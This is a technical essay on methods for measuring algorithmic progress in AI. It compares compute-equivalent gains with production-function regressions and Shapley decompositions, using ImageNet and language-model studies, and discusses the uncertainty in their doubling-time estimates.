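# Production-function regressions and Shapley decompositions as alternatives to compute-equivalent measures of algorithmic progress

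## Compute-equivalence and why alternatives to it are sought

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement that comes from better technique, such as a better network design, training procedure, or use of the same data. More computing power and more data also improve AI systems, and all three have grown together since about 2012, so researchers need a method for separating their effects. The usual method, compute-equivalence, expresses a gain in technique as the extra computing power that would have produced the same improvement. There are two alternatives. One fits an equation, called a production function, to the results of many AI models and treats the part that depends on the calendar date as algorithmic progress. The other uses the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, to divide an improvement among its causes.

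The models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters to bring its output closer to the right answer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Researchers mostly judge the result by loss or benchmark accuracy. Loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a language model, it is the average penalty for giving too little probability to the word that actually came next. Text can't be predicted perfectly, so some loss always remains, and the part above this floor is called the reducible loss. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions in a fixed test that the model gets right. The standard test in image recognition has long been ImageNet, a large set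 of labelled photographs. Top-1 accuracy counts only the model's first guess, while top-5 accuracy gives credit if the right label is among its first five.

Performance scores are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. The first gain divides the number of errors by about 500, while the second doesn't even halve it. Comparing scores across fields is harder still, because nobody can say how many points on a mathematics test equal a given fall in a language model's loss.

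### The compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is a natural common unit, because more of it improves nearly every kind of model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare add-on techniques such as giving a model a calculator or a web browser. They start with a model trained with compute $C$ using the old algorithm, called the reference algorithm, and apply the new technique at the same $C$. They then estimate the compute $C'$ that the reference algorithm would need to match the improved performance. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$, which is always relative to the reference algorithm.

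Suppose an old algorithm reaches 70% accuracy with $10^{20}$ FLOP and a new one reaches 75% with the same budget. If the old algorithm needs $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to reach 75%, the compute-equivalent gain is 4.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain. A laboratory that trains the new algorithm with $10^{21}$ FLOP has an effective compute of $4 \times 10^{21}$, meaning that it gets what the old algorithm would have delivered with that much. (This takes for granted that the factor of 4 still holds at the larger size, which is not always so: Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a gain of 7.9 for one change of network design at an easy loss level and 29 at a harder one.)

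The doubling time is the time in which algorithmic progress alone doubles effective compute. If the new algorithm came 24 months after the old one, a gain of 4 is two doublings, so the doubling time is 12 months. In general, a gain of $G$ over $m$ months gives a doubling time of $m \ln 2 / \ln G$ months. Some authors report the same quantity as the halving time of the compute required for a fixed result.

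### Hernandez and Brown's fixed threshold

Scaling up an old algorithm until it matches a new one takes a lot of compute, so Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, instead measured how little compute newer models needed to match an old one. Their target was the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They re-trained a series of later classifiers, mostly from existing open-source code with few adjustments, and counted the compute each one used to reach that accuracy.

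AlexNet needed 90 epochs (full passes over the training images) at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. That is about 22 times fewer passes at half the compute per image, a 44-fold saving. Total compute fell from about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to $6 \times 10^{15}$. (The paper labels its totals as teraflop/s-days, but they match the epoch and per-image figures only in units of $10^{15}$ FLOP, with a factor of three because training on an image takes about three times as much compute as classifying it. The ratio is the same either way.) Over seven years, a 44-fold saving means that efficiency doubled every 16 months.

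That figure describes image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. Recent estimates for language models imply much faster progress, though they are very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a 10-fold gain per year, a doubling time of under four months, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

Doubling times can be ranked across domains because they aren't expressed in domain-specific units such as accuracy points or game ratings. Hernandez and Brown made the same comparison in other domains with thinner data. In machine translation, the Transformer, a 2017 network design, matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, for a doubling time of 6 months. They found 4 months for the board game Go and only 25 days for the video game Dota 2. They warn that these two figures cover short periods and mostly the work of one research group.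 Such a list is meant to show where technique is improving fastest, apart from growth in budgets. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compiled a longer list and placed language modelling, at 8.4 months, among the fastest fields, well ahead of the two-year doubling associated with Moore's law for computer chips.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also inform policy. A government that regulates AI models above a certain training compute has to lower that threshold as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. This means it halves every two to seven and a half months, a range that would be hard for a regulator to plan around.

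### The answer depends on the level chosen

Part of the spread in estimates comes from the method itself, because the result depends on the performance level chosen for the comparison.

In Hernandez and Brown's re-training, VGG-11, a later network than AlexNet, reached 86.8% top-5 accuracy against AlexNet's 79.0%. Yet it needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's level, 368 units against 266. By that measure the newer network is worse, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.7. Its advantage appears only at accuracies that AlexNet, as they trained it, never reached.

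The measured gain is also sensitive to small changes in the accuracy target. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs and improved by 0.3 points over the rest. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped at epoch 62, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) began their case for a different method with this point. For each of five levels of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, they estimated how long it took the required compute to halve. The last column below gives each halving time as a yearly factor.

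| Top-1 accuracy to reach | Halving time of required compute | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000-fold |

These figures are also historical, and Erdil and Besiroglu give no error bars for them. The bottom row can't be a real rate of progress, since it implies that the compute needed to train an image classifier fell by a factor of 250,000 in a year. Very few networks had reached 88%, so the estimate probably rests on a handful of models published close together, and one that needed unusually little compute is enough to change the fitted trend.

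The halving times in the rest of the table vary much less than the headline contrast suggests. Between 60% and 80%, the halving time changes by only a month. Hernandez and Brown similarly got 17 months instead of 16 when they repeated their calculation at the level of ResNet-50, a stronger network with 92.9% top-5 accuracy. So the method looks fairly stable at levels that many models have long since passed, but it becomes unstable near the frontier, the region forecasters care about.

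The choice of accuracy level also does not explain the whole difference between the two papers' estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu prefer a regression estimate of about 9 months, and they attribute the gap from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months partly to the low accuracy level that Hernandez and Brown chose. But AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%, and Erdil and Besiroglu's own table already gives 7.7 months at 60%, less than half of 16. Something else must also contribute, possibly the data. Erdil and Besiroglu used results as originally published and left out re-implementations, while Hernandez and Brown re-trained old networks with newer code. Hernandez and Brown note that their AlexNet probably had a better starting configuration than the 2012 original, which would shrink the measured gain.

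The problem persists in newer models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied the fixed-level method to language models from 2023 to 2025, measuring capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. The required compute fell about 30,000-fold a year at an index score of 45, but only 2.1-fold a year at a score of 50. The second figure comes from two models released five weeks apart, and Scher gave it no weight in his average. His median across levels was 16-fold a year and his weighted mean about 60-fold. A commenter objected that such widely scattered results show the method is unreliable. Scher replied that he does not trust any particular number either, but that even the low estimates are mostly above the 3-fold a year he used to believe in. Both points seem right, but ranking domains requires more precision, since it means distinguishing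 a 6-month doubling time from a 16-month one.

### Why an early model may never reach a late threshold

Often no amount of compute would bring the early model up to the modern level, so this problem cannot always be fixed by scaling up the early model and measuring the compute required.

A hypothetical reference algorithm has an error rate of $15\% + 25\%/C^{1/4}$, where $C$ is training compute as a multiple of the first run's. The first run reaches 60% accuracy. Reaching 70% takes about 8 times as much compute, 80% takes 625 times, and 84% takes about 390,000 times. The algorithm can't reach 88%, because more compute doesn't reduce the 15%. Relative to this algorithm, a new one that reaches 70% with the first run's compute has a compute-equivalent gain of about 8. One that reaches 88% with the same compute has an infinite gain, which isn't useful for ranking algorithms.

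A floor of this kind can come from the data or from the design of the network. In scaling laws for neural networks, part of the error depends on the size of the network and part on the size of the dataset, so more passes over the same images eventually stop helping. Even without a floor, the compute required can rise so steeply that the figure means little. Hernandez and Brown guess that DQN, an early game-playing system, could easily have needed 1,000 times the compute or more to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go. They add that such factors are large and mostly unmeasured for the first system to reach any new capability, so their 44-fold estimate may badly understate progress. Where the number becomes astronomical, they recommend studying the whole curve of performance against compute.

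Accuracy scores are also difficult to use because they run from 0% to 100% and flatten at both ends. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. Comparing them at any level on that test would miss this difference. Strong models bunch together near full marks, and most benchmarks reach that point within months or a few years, so a level that separates old models from new ones is useful only temporarily.

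### What the alternatives take in and give out

A production-function regression starts from a table with one row for each published model, listing its performance, training compute, dataset size, publication date, and sometimes number of parameters. The regression fits one equation to all the rows. It estimates a scaling exponent for each input, which measures how quickly the error falls as that input grows, and a time trend, which measures how much performance improves per year when the inputs stay the same. Dividing the time trend by the exponent for compute gives the yearly growth of effective compute, and from that a doubling time. Models at every performance level contribute to the fit, so researchers don't have to choose a level, but they do have to choose the form of the equation. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of a 9-month doubling time comes from such a fit. Its 95% interval runs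 from 3.6 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

A Shapley decomposition starts with an earlier model, a later model, and an equation (usually the fitted regression) that predicts performance for any mixture of their compute, data and algorithms. It replaces the earlier model's inputs with the later model's one at a time and records the gain at each step. Because each gain depends on which inputs have already been replaced, the calculation averages over every possible order. The result is a percentage for each of compute, data and algorithms, which together add up to the whole improvement. Given measurements of individual innovations, the same averaging can divide the algorithmic share among them. These shares don't measure how fast algorithms improved, and a field can show a large algorithmic share merely because its compute budgets grew slowly.

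## Regression models of performance on compute, data, parameters and time

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs become output. A common form is $Q = A(t)\,F(K, W)$, where $Q$ is output, $K$ is capital, $W$ is hours of work and $A(t)$ is a multiplier that changes over time. In 1957 Robert Solow estimated how much of the growth in American output came from growth in capital and labour. He called the rest, the rise in $A(t)$, technical change, a term he used for anything that shifts the function, including better machines and better-educated workers. Regressions of AI performance replace output with accuracy or loss, and capital and labour with compute, data and parameters. The time trend corresponds to $A(t)$, and it measures algorithmic progress only if the regression can separate its effect from that of compute budgets, which grew over the same years.

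### Image classification: compute and data as two limits on accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu treat top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, $P$, as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

$$P = \sigma(u)\,\sigma(v), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The number $u$ stands for effective compute and $v$ for effective data:

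$$u = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\,t + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln(\text{compute})$$

$$v = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}\,t + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln(\text{data})$$

Here $t$ is the publication year minus 2012. Data is the number of training images. Data and compute are both measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so their logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Each has a scaling exponent and a time trend, so better technique can reduce the compute needed for a given performance, which Erdil and Besiroglu call compute-augmenting progress, or reduce the data needed, which they call data-augmenting progress.

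| Coefficient | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ (compute, starting level) | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ (compute, time trend) | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ (compute, scaling exponent) | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| $\beta_1$ (data, starting level) | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| $\beta_{\text{year}}$ (data, time trend) | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
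| $\beta_{\text{data}}$ (data, scaling exponent) | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

(Erdil and Besiroglu's table labels these as 95% intervals, but their text calls them 90%.)

For AlexNet, $u = 0.889$ and $v = 1.783$, so $\sigma(u) = 0.71$ and $\sigma(v) = 0.86$, and the equation predicts an accuracy of 61%, close to the real 63%. Ten times the compute in 2012 would have raised the prediction to 66%. Unlimited compute would have raised it only to 86%, because $\sigma(v)$ doesn't change unless the network gets more images or better technique. The equation therefore limits the accuracy an early algorithm can reach with a given dataset. With AlexNet's compute and images but the technique of 2018, the prediction is 75%. The time trends measure this 14-point rise in accuracy, before any conversion into compute.

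The link to scaling laws appears at high accuracy, where $\sigma(x)$ is close to $1 - e^{-x}$. The error rate is then approximately

$$1 - P \approx \frac{\tilde{A}}{\text{compute}^{\,0.154}} + \frac{\tilde{B}}{\text{data}^{\,0.063}}$$

where $\tilde{A}$ shrinks by about 15% a year and $\tilde{B}$ by about 2%. Ten times the compute cuts the compute part of the error by 30%, and ten times the data cuts the data part by about 14%. The approximation is poor for early networks. For AlexNet it gives an error of 58%, while the full equation gives 39%.

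The dataset extends one by Neil Thompson and colleagues and contains 124 classifiers. Erdil and Besiroglu took at most three from any paper and left out networks designed by automated search, because these probably scale differently. Most papers don't report training compute, so they estimated it by multiplying the operations needed to classify one image by three, by the number of training images and by the number of epochs. Where they had only the hardware and the training time, they multiplied processor time by peak speed and by a utilisation rate, often an assumed 30%. Their figure for AlexNet is $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, about 1.7 times what Hernandez and Brown counted when they re-trained it. Errors of this size matter because random error in an input usually makes a regression understate that input's effect, and a compute exponent that is too small makes algorithmic progress look faster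 than it was.

With only 124 data points, the coefficients on data are hard to estimate, and without priors they took unrealistic values in about 5% of the resampled datasets. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore add normal priors centred on zero, which penalise large coefficients. The priors have a variance of 1 for the two starting levels and 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3) for the trends and exponents. They chose these widths because they gave the best predictions in leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the equation to every network but one, predicts that one, and repeats this for each network. (They write that the starting levels have the tighter priors, but their printed equation gives them the wider ones.) The estimates of 0.159 and 0.154 are about half a standard deviation from zero, so the priors shrink them only slightly.

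Those datasets come from bootstrapping, which measures uncertainty by drawing new datasets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and fitting the equation to each. Erdil and Besiroglu did this 100 times because the usual formulas for standard errors fail when, as here, very different solutions match the data about equally well. A different solution fit best in 2% to 5% of the resamples, depending on the exact form of the equation. Erdil and Besiroglu also chose a constant yearly trend because most of their networks come from the later years, and they warn that the fit isn't evidence that progress was constant.

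### Language models: a scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It gives the loss $L$ of a language model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens (words or pieces of words):

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, the term with $N$ is the loss from having a finite model, and the term with $D$ is the loss from having a finite dataset. Unlike the image equation, this one has no separate input for compute, because parameters and data together determine compute.

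Ho and colleagues then suppose that better technique makes a model behave as if it were larger and had read more text. Effective parameters and effective data both grow exponentially with the date, even if $N$ and $D$ stay the same. Putting them into the scaling law gives

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\, e^{-a t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\, e^{-b t}$$

where $t$ is the time in years since a reference date, $a$ is the time trend for parameters and $b$ is the time trend for data. Effective parameters then grow at a rate of $a/\alpha$ a year and effective data at $b/\beta$ a year.

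Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers published between 2012 and 2023. About 231 of these had the loss, date, parameter count and dataset size that the equation needs. The losses come from tests on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. Papers usually report the loss as perplexity, $e^L$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 20. For 25 models, Ho and colleagues ran the evaluations themselves. They kept at most three models per paper and excluded models that look text up while answering, compressed models, and models trained to imitate another model.

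These published scores aren't strictly comparable. Splitting words into pieces lowered perplexity by about 30% in one otherwise unchanged network. Undoing the formatting quirks of WikiText-103 lowered it by about 10%, which is roughly the reduction Ho and colleagues estimate for one year of algorithmic progress. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to one model's training data cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues argue that such differences mostly add noise, because changes in evaluation habits probably shift perplexity by much less than 10% a year. That seems plausible for most of these differences, but they also estimate that longer context (the amount of preceding text that a model can use) could have produced an improvement 10% to 60% as large as that from all measured algorithmic progress. Whether longer context counts as algorithmic progress depends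 partly on the definition.

In the later, NeurIPS version of the paper, Ho and colleagues also checked which models had trained on the benchmark's test text. About 85% had trained on the training portion of the benchmark but not the test portion, and about 2% had trained on neither, leaving roughly 13% that had trained on the test text. Refitting the equation to the 85% changed the doubling time only from 6.1 to 5.7 months, so training on the test text doesn't seem to drive the result.

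#### Choosing among ninety versions

A scaling law can include time in many ways, so Ho and colleagues tried 15 forms of the equation. Some allow progress only in parameters or only in data, some give each test collection its own constants, exponents or trends, and some let the exponents change over time. They combined each form with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients and scored all 90 versions by leave-one-out cross-validation.

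Ho and colleagues prefer a version with separate constants $A$ and $B$ for each test collection but the same exponents and trends for all three. It explains about 91% of the variation in held-out results. In the March 2024 preprint, its mean squared error was almost the same as that of the best-fitting version (0.0486 against 0.0485), but the gap is wider on the corrected data in the NeurIPS paper (about 0.048 against 0.042). They kept it because it has fewer coefficients and gives one rate of progress. That is reasonable for a headline number, but the best-fitting version gives a different rate, and so a different doubling time, for each test collection.

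One of the 15 forms, which is close to Solow's equation, multiplies the whole loss by a single factor that shrinks each year, instead of using separate trends for parameters and data. Economists call this kind of technical change Hicks-neutral because it doesn't favour one input over another. This form predicted about as well as the preferred version, so the data give little reason to prefer either account of progress.

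Including a time trend improves the predictions. When Ho and colleagues fitted the same scaling law without one, its mean squared error on the corrected data was at least 0.063, about a third higher than the preferred version's 0.047. Even with the trend, individual predictions typically miss by about 0.22, or roughly 24% in perplexity, if the error is measured in units of loss. That is more than two years of the progress the equation is meant to measure, so the estimate of the trend depends on averaging over many models.

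#### The missing floor

The preferred version also sets the irreducible loss $E$ to zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict text perfectly. Ho and colleagues left $E$ out because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. They report that including it makes little difference, with a doubling time of 8.8 months with $E$ and 8.4 without it in the preprint, and 5.4 with it and 6.1 without it in the NeurIPS version. However, the fitted $E$ was zero for WikiText-103 and slightly below zero for WikiText-2, which is impossible for a real loss. The check therefore mostly compares an $E$ of zero with an $E$ of about zero, and provides little evidence of how a realistic value would change the estimates.

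The fitted coefficients in the two versions are as follows.

| Coefficient | Preprint, March 2024 (95% interval) | NeurIPS version (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ (parameters, scaling exponent) | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) | 0.083 (0.058 to 0.102) |
| $a$ (parameters, time trend) | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.032 to 0.017) |
| $\beta$ (data, scaling exponent) | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) | 0.030 (0.020 to 0.050) |
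| $b$ (data, time trend) | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) | 0.038 (0.017 to 0.082) |

### From coefficients to doubling times

In the image equation, $t$ years of better technique add $0.159\,t$ to $u$. Multiplying compute by a factor $G$ adds $0.154 \ln G$. The two have the same effect when

$$\ln G = \frac{0.159}{0.154}\, t$$

and setting $G = 2$ gives the doubling time:

$$t = \ln 2 \times \frac{0.154}{0.159} \approx 0.67 \text{ years, or about 8 months}$$

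Erdil and Besiroglu publish a doubling time of 9 months (8.95 before rounding), which is the mean over the bootstrap resamples. It is longer than the 8 months from the table because the time trend is in the denominator, so a resample with a weak trend gives a very long doubling time, and a few of those raise the mean. In yearly terms, the published 95% interval runs from a 1.4-fold to a 10-fold gain in effective compute.

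They also say that technique expands the effective compute budget by "100.96%" a year. This is a logarithmic growth rate, so effective compute grows each year by a factor of $e^{1.01}$, or about 2.7, rather than doubling.

This calculation leaves out data-augmenting progress. The growth rate for effective data is $0.019/0.063$, about 0.3 a year in logarithms, with a published interval from −47% to 134%. Its sign is uncertain, so leaving this progress out is understandable. But the 9-month figure for images therefore covers only one of the two kinds of progress in the equation, while the language estimate covers both.

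For language models there are two growth rates to combine. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so $C \approx 6ND$, and the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. With the preprint's coefficients:

- Effective parameters double in $\ln 2 \times 0.068/0.004 \approx 11.8$ years, or 141 months.
- Effective data double in $\ln 2 \times 0.040/0.036 \approx 0.77$ years, or 9.2 months.
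- Effective compute doubles in $1/(1/141 + 1/9.2) \approx 8.7$ months.

The published median is 8.4 months. The same calculation with the NeurIPS coefficients gives 6.6 months, against a published median of 6.1.

Nearly all of this progress comes from the data trend, which would suggest that language models learned to get more out of each token while hardly improving their use of parameters. The split is much less certain than the total. In the bootstrap resamples, the two trends move in opposite directions: when the parameter trend comes out high, the data trend comes out low. Their sum is positive in about 95% of resamples. The fit can detect that loss fell with the date, but it can't say with any confidence which term was responsible. (A better dataset also looks the same in this equation as a better use of data, so some of the gain may come from cleaner text.)

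#### Two sets of intervals

The abstract of the March 2024 preprint gives a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The abstract of the NeurIPS version also gives about 8 months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The second interval is much wider despite its lower confidence level, mainly because it comes from a pool of many versions of the equation, while the preprint's comes from the preferred version alone.

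| Estimate | Preprint: median (95% interval) | NeurIPS: median (95% interval) | NeurIPS: 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Pool of versions | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) | 1.7 to 22.5 |

Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues rechecked the dataset and fixed errors, which moved the preferred estimate from 8.4 to 6.1 months. They also changed the pool, which at first contained the ten best combinations of equation and penalty and could include the same equation several times. It now contains each form of the equation once, with its best penalty, so it reflects more of the disagreement between forms. They say there is reason to be sceptical of the very fast end of these intervals. A doubling time of 0.9 months would mean a gain of about 10,000-fold in a year.

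The estimates also depend on how training data is defined. The main estimates use the size of the dataset, regardless of how many times a model was trained on it. Counting every token processed in training, including repeats, gives a median of 3.0 months on the corrected data. Assuming one pass where a paper doesn't report the number of passes gives 1.7 months and an interval that includes zero progress. Assuming that repeated passes have diminishing returns brings the median back to between 3.4 and 5.8 months. Ho and colleagues prefer dataset size for its simplicity, and note that some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes, which makes a raw token count misleading. But the formula $C \approx 6ND$ holds only when $D$ counts every token processed in training, so using dataset size understates the compute of models trained for many passes on a small dataset.

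#### The answer is a compute-equivalent gain again

Both calculations measure a compute-equivalent gain, the extra compute that would have lowered the loss or raised the accuracy as much as a year of improvements in technique did. The resulting doubling time therefore has the same meaning as Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

Ho and colleagues show the equivalence directly in a second calculation. They work out how far the loss falls if the compute budget doubles and the extra compute goes to parameters and data in the best proportion, then find how long the time trends take to produce the same fall. The result is 8.6 months in the preprint and 6.1 in the NeurIPS version, almost identical to the formula's results. They agree because, when parameters and data are always in the best proportion, the loss depends only on the product of effective parameters and effective data, so doubling effective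 compute through better technique has the same effect on the loss as doubling physical compute.

The doubling time is therefore very sensitive to the scaling exponent. With the preprint's coefficients, and compute split optimally, the loss falls as compute to the power $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta) \approx 0.025$. Doubling compute lowers the loss by only 1.7%, and a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by 2.4%. Because the doubling time is the ratio of these two small effects, a modest error in either one changes it a lot. If the true exponent were twice as large and the time trend the same, the doubling time would be twice as long.

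Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of around 0.3 for parameters and data, several times larger than the 0.068 and 0.040 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Ho and colleagues suggest that the range of their data explains the difference. About 80% of their models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, where a steep curve with a floor and a shallow curve without one have similar slopes. If so, their equation would be usable inside that range but unreliable outside it, and frontier models had already passed $10^{22}$ FLOP by 2020.

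The conversion also brings back the problem of matching one algorithm to another. In the image equation, the compute trend alone implies a 490-fold gain in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. But according to the same fitted equation, the 2012 algorithm would need about 1,070 times as much compute to reach the 2018 prediction of 75% with the same images, because the added compute would also have to make up for the small improvement in data use. The doubling time would then be 7.2 months instead of 8.1. The gap between the two estimates widens at higher accuracies, and no amount of compute would take the 2012 algorithm past its 86% ceiling.

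Ho and colleagues also ran the older, fixed-threshold method on their own data, which provides a check on the regression. The preprint reports doubling times of 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, 5.9 at the level of GPT-2 and 6.9 at the level of Gopher, three language models from 2019 to 2021. The NeurIPS version, which uses corrected data, reports 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 for ALiBi. Both are above 11.3 months, the upper end of the preferred regression's 90% interval. Ho and colleagues note that they fall within the pooled interval, but that interval is so wide that nearly any estimate would. They also say that few later models with known compute reach each level, so the direct estimates are imprecise too. Still, the two methods disagree by a factor of two or more on the same set of models.

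*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists the 8-month doubling time from Ho and colleagues next to two other estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year, a doubling time of about 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3-fold a year, or about 7.5 months, from open models after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The three numbers are similar, but one is a guess and another comes from prices, so their agreement isn't strong support for the regression.

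### Why compute alone is a poor input

Since the answer comes out in units of compute, it might seem simpler to use total compute as the only input from the start:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{\gamma}}\, e^{-a t}$$

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation and rejected it. They estimated the exponent $\gamma$ at 0.004, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.012. The models in their dataset span more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, and at this exponent a hundred-million-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 7%. The fit therefore attributes nearly all of the improvement since 2012 to the date. The doubling time falls to between 1 and 5 months, a yearly gain of 5-fold to 4,000-fold.

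They give two reasons why the form of the equation is wrong. The first is that parameters and data can't fully replace each other. A model with one parameter trained on $10^{24}$ tokens uses as much compute as a model with $10^{12}$ parameters trained on $10^{12}$ tokens, so the compute-only equation predicts the same loss for both. Under the original scaling law, the one-parameter model would have a very high loss because the parameter term would stay very large. Nobody trains such a model, but the ratio of parameters to tokens varies by more than five orders of magnitude across the dataset.

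Their other reason is algebraic. If the two terms of the scaling law have the same constant and the same exponent $\alpha$, their sum is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{1}{D^{\alpha}} = \frac{N^{\alpha} + D^{\alpha}}{(ND)^{\alpha}}$$

The numerator grows with the model and the dataset, so the loss falls more slowly than $(ND)^{-\alpha}$. An equation with compute alone has no such numerator, so its fitted exponent is smaller. This explains only part of the drop. When $N$ and $D$ are equal, the sum is exactly proportional to $C^{-\alpha/2}$, so the exponent should fall by half, from around 0.05 to around 0.025, but the fitted exponent is 0.004. The lopsided models are a more likely cause of the rest. A model with many parameters and little text uses a lot of compute and still has a poor loss, and enough models like that would make compute look nearly useless.

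In the preprint's cross-validation, the compute-only equation, which also includes the date, had a mean squared error of 0.72, about 15 times the preferred version's 0.049. The 0.72 is suspiciously high. The preferred version explains 91% of the variation, so the total variance of the losses must be around 0.54, and predicting the average loss for every model would give a smaller error than 0.72. An equation with both compute and the date should do better than that, which suggests that something went wrong in the data or the fitting.

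The corrected results support this suspicion. In the NeurIPS version, the compute-only equation has an error of about 0.055, against 0.047 for the preferred version, or about 1.2 times as high rather than 15 times. It also does better at every penalty strength than the two comparison equations with no time trend. Ho and colleagues nonetheless repeat the earlier claim that it performs far worse than any other model they considered, and they give the same exponent of 0.004 with the same interval. The exponent and interval may therefore come from the old data.

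So the case against the compute-only equation now depends mostly on the equation's implausible doubling times and on the argument about parameters and data. I find the argument about parameters and data convincing on its own.

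## What the time trend can and cannot separate from compute growth

Compute budgets and datasets grew over the same years that technique improved. A regression can separate their effects only if the data include models that break this pattern, such as a small model trained recently or a very large one trained early. Without such models, the regression cannot determine the time trend.

Suppose that reducible loss follows the compute-only equation, $A\,C^{-\gamma}e^{-at}$, and that every laboratory's compute grows at the same logarithmic rate $g$. Reducible loss then falls each year at the logarithmic rate

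$$s = \gamma g + a$$

Researchers can observe $s$ and $g$, but many pairs of $\gamma$ and $a$ add up to the same $s$. A larger exponent with a weaker trend gives exactly the same predictions. The growth of effective compute through better technique is

$$\frac{a}{\gamma} = \frac{s}{\gamma} - g$$

so it depends on which exponent the researcher settles on. In the table below, reducible loss falls by about 6% a year while compute quadruples every year, which is roughly how fast real budgets have grown.

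| Exponent $\gamma$ | Time trend $a$ | Share of the fall in loss due to technique | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 77% | 1.8 months |
| 0.02 | 0.032 | 54% | 5.2 months |
| 0.03 | 0.018 | 31% | 14 months |
| 0.04 | 0.005 | 8% | 73 months |

All four rows fit such data equally well. At an exponent of 0.043 algorithmic progress disappears, and above that technique would have been getting worse. (Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that compute growth itself produced most of the measured algorithmic gains.)

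Real datasets aren't this bad, because researchers train models of very different sizes in the same year. But Ho and colleagues list as a limitation that scaling and better algorithms arrived together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. When they dropped the transformers, almost half of the models, the median doubling time was still 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. They also tested whether the rate of progress changed after a cutoff year, using cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they call the test under-powered. So the regression can give an average rate for 2012 to 2023, but it can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

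### Parameters or data?

In the language-model regression, the split between the parameter trend and the data trend is far less certain than their total, and neither trend differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

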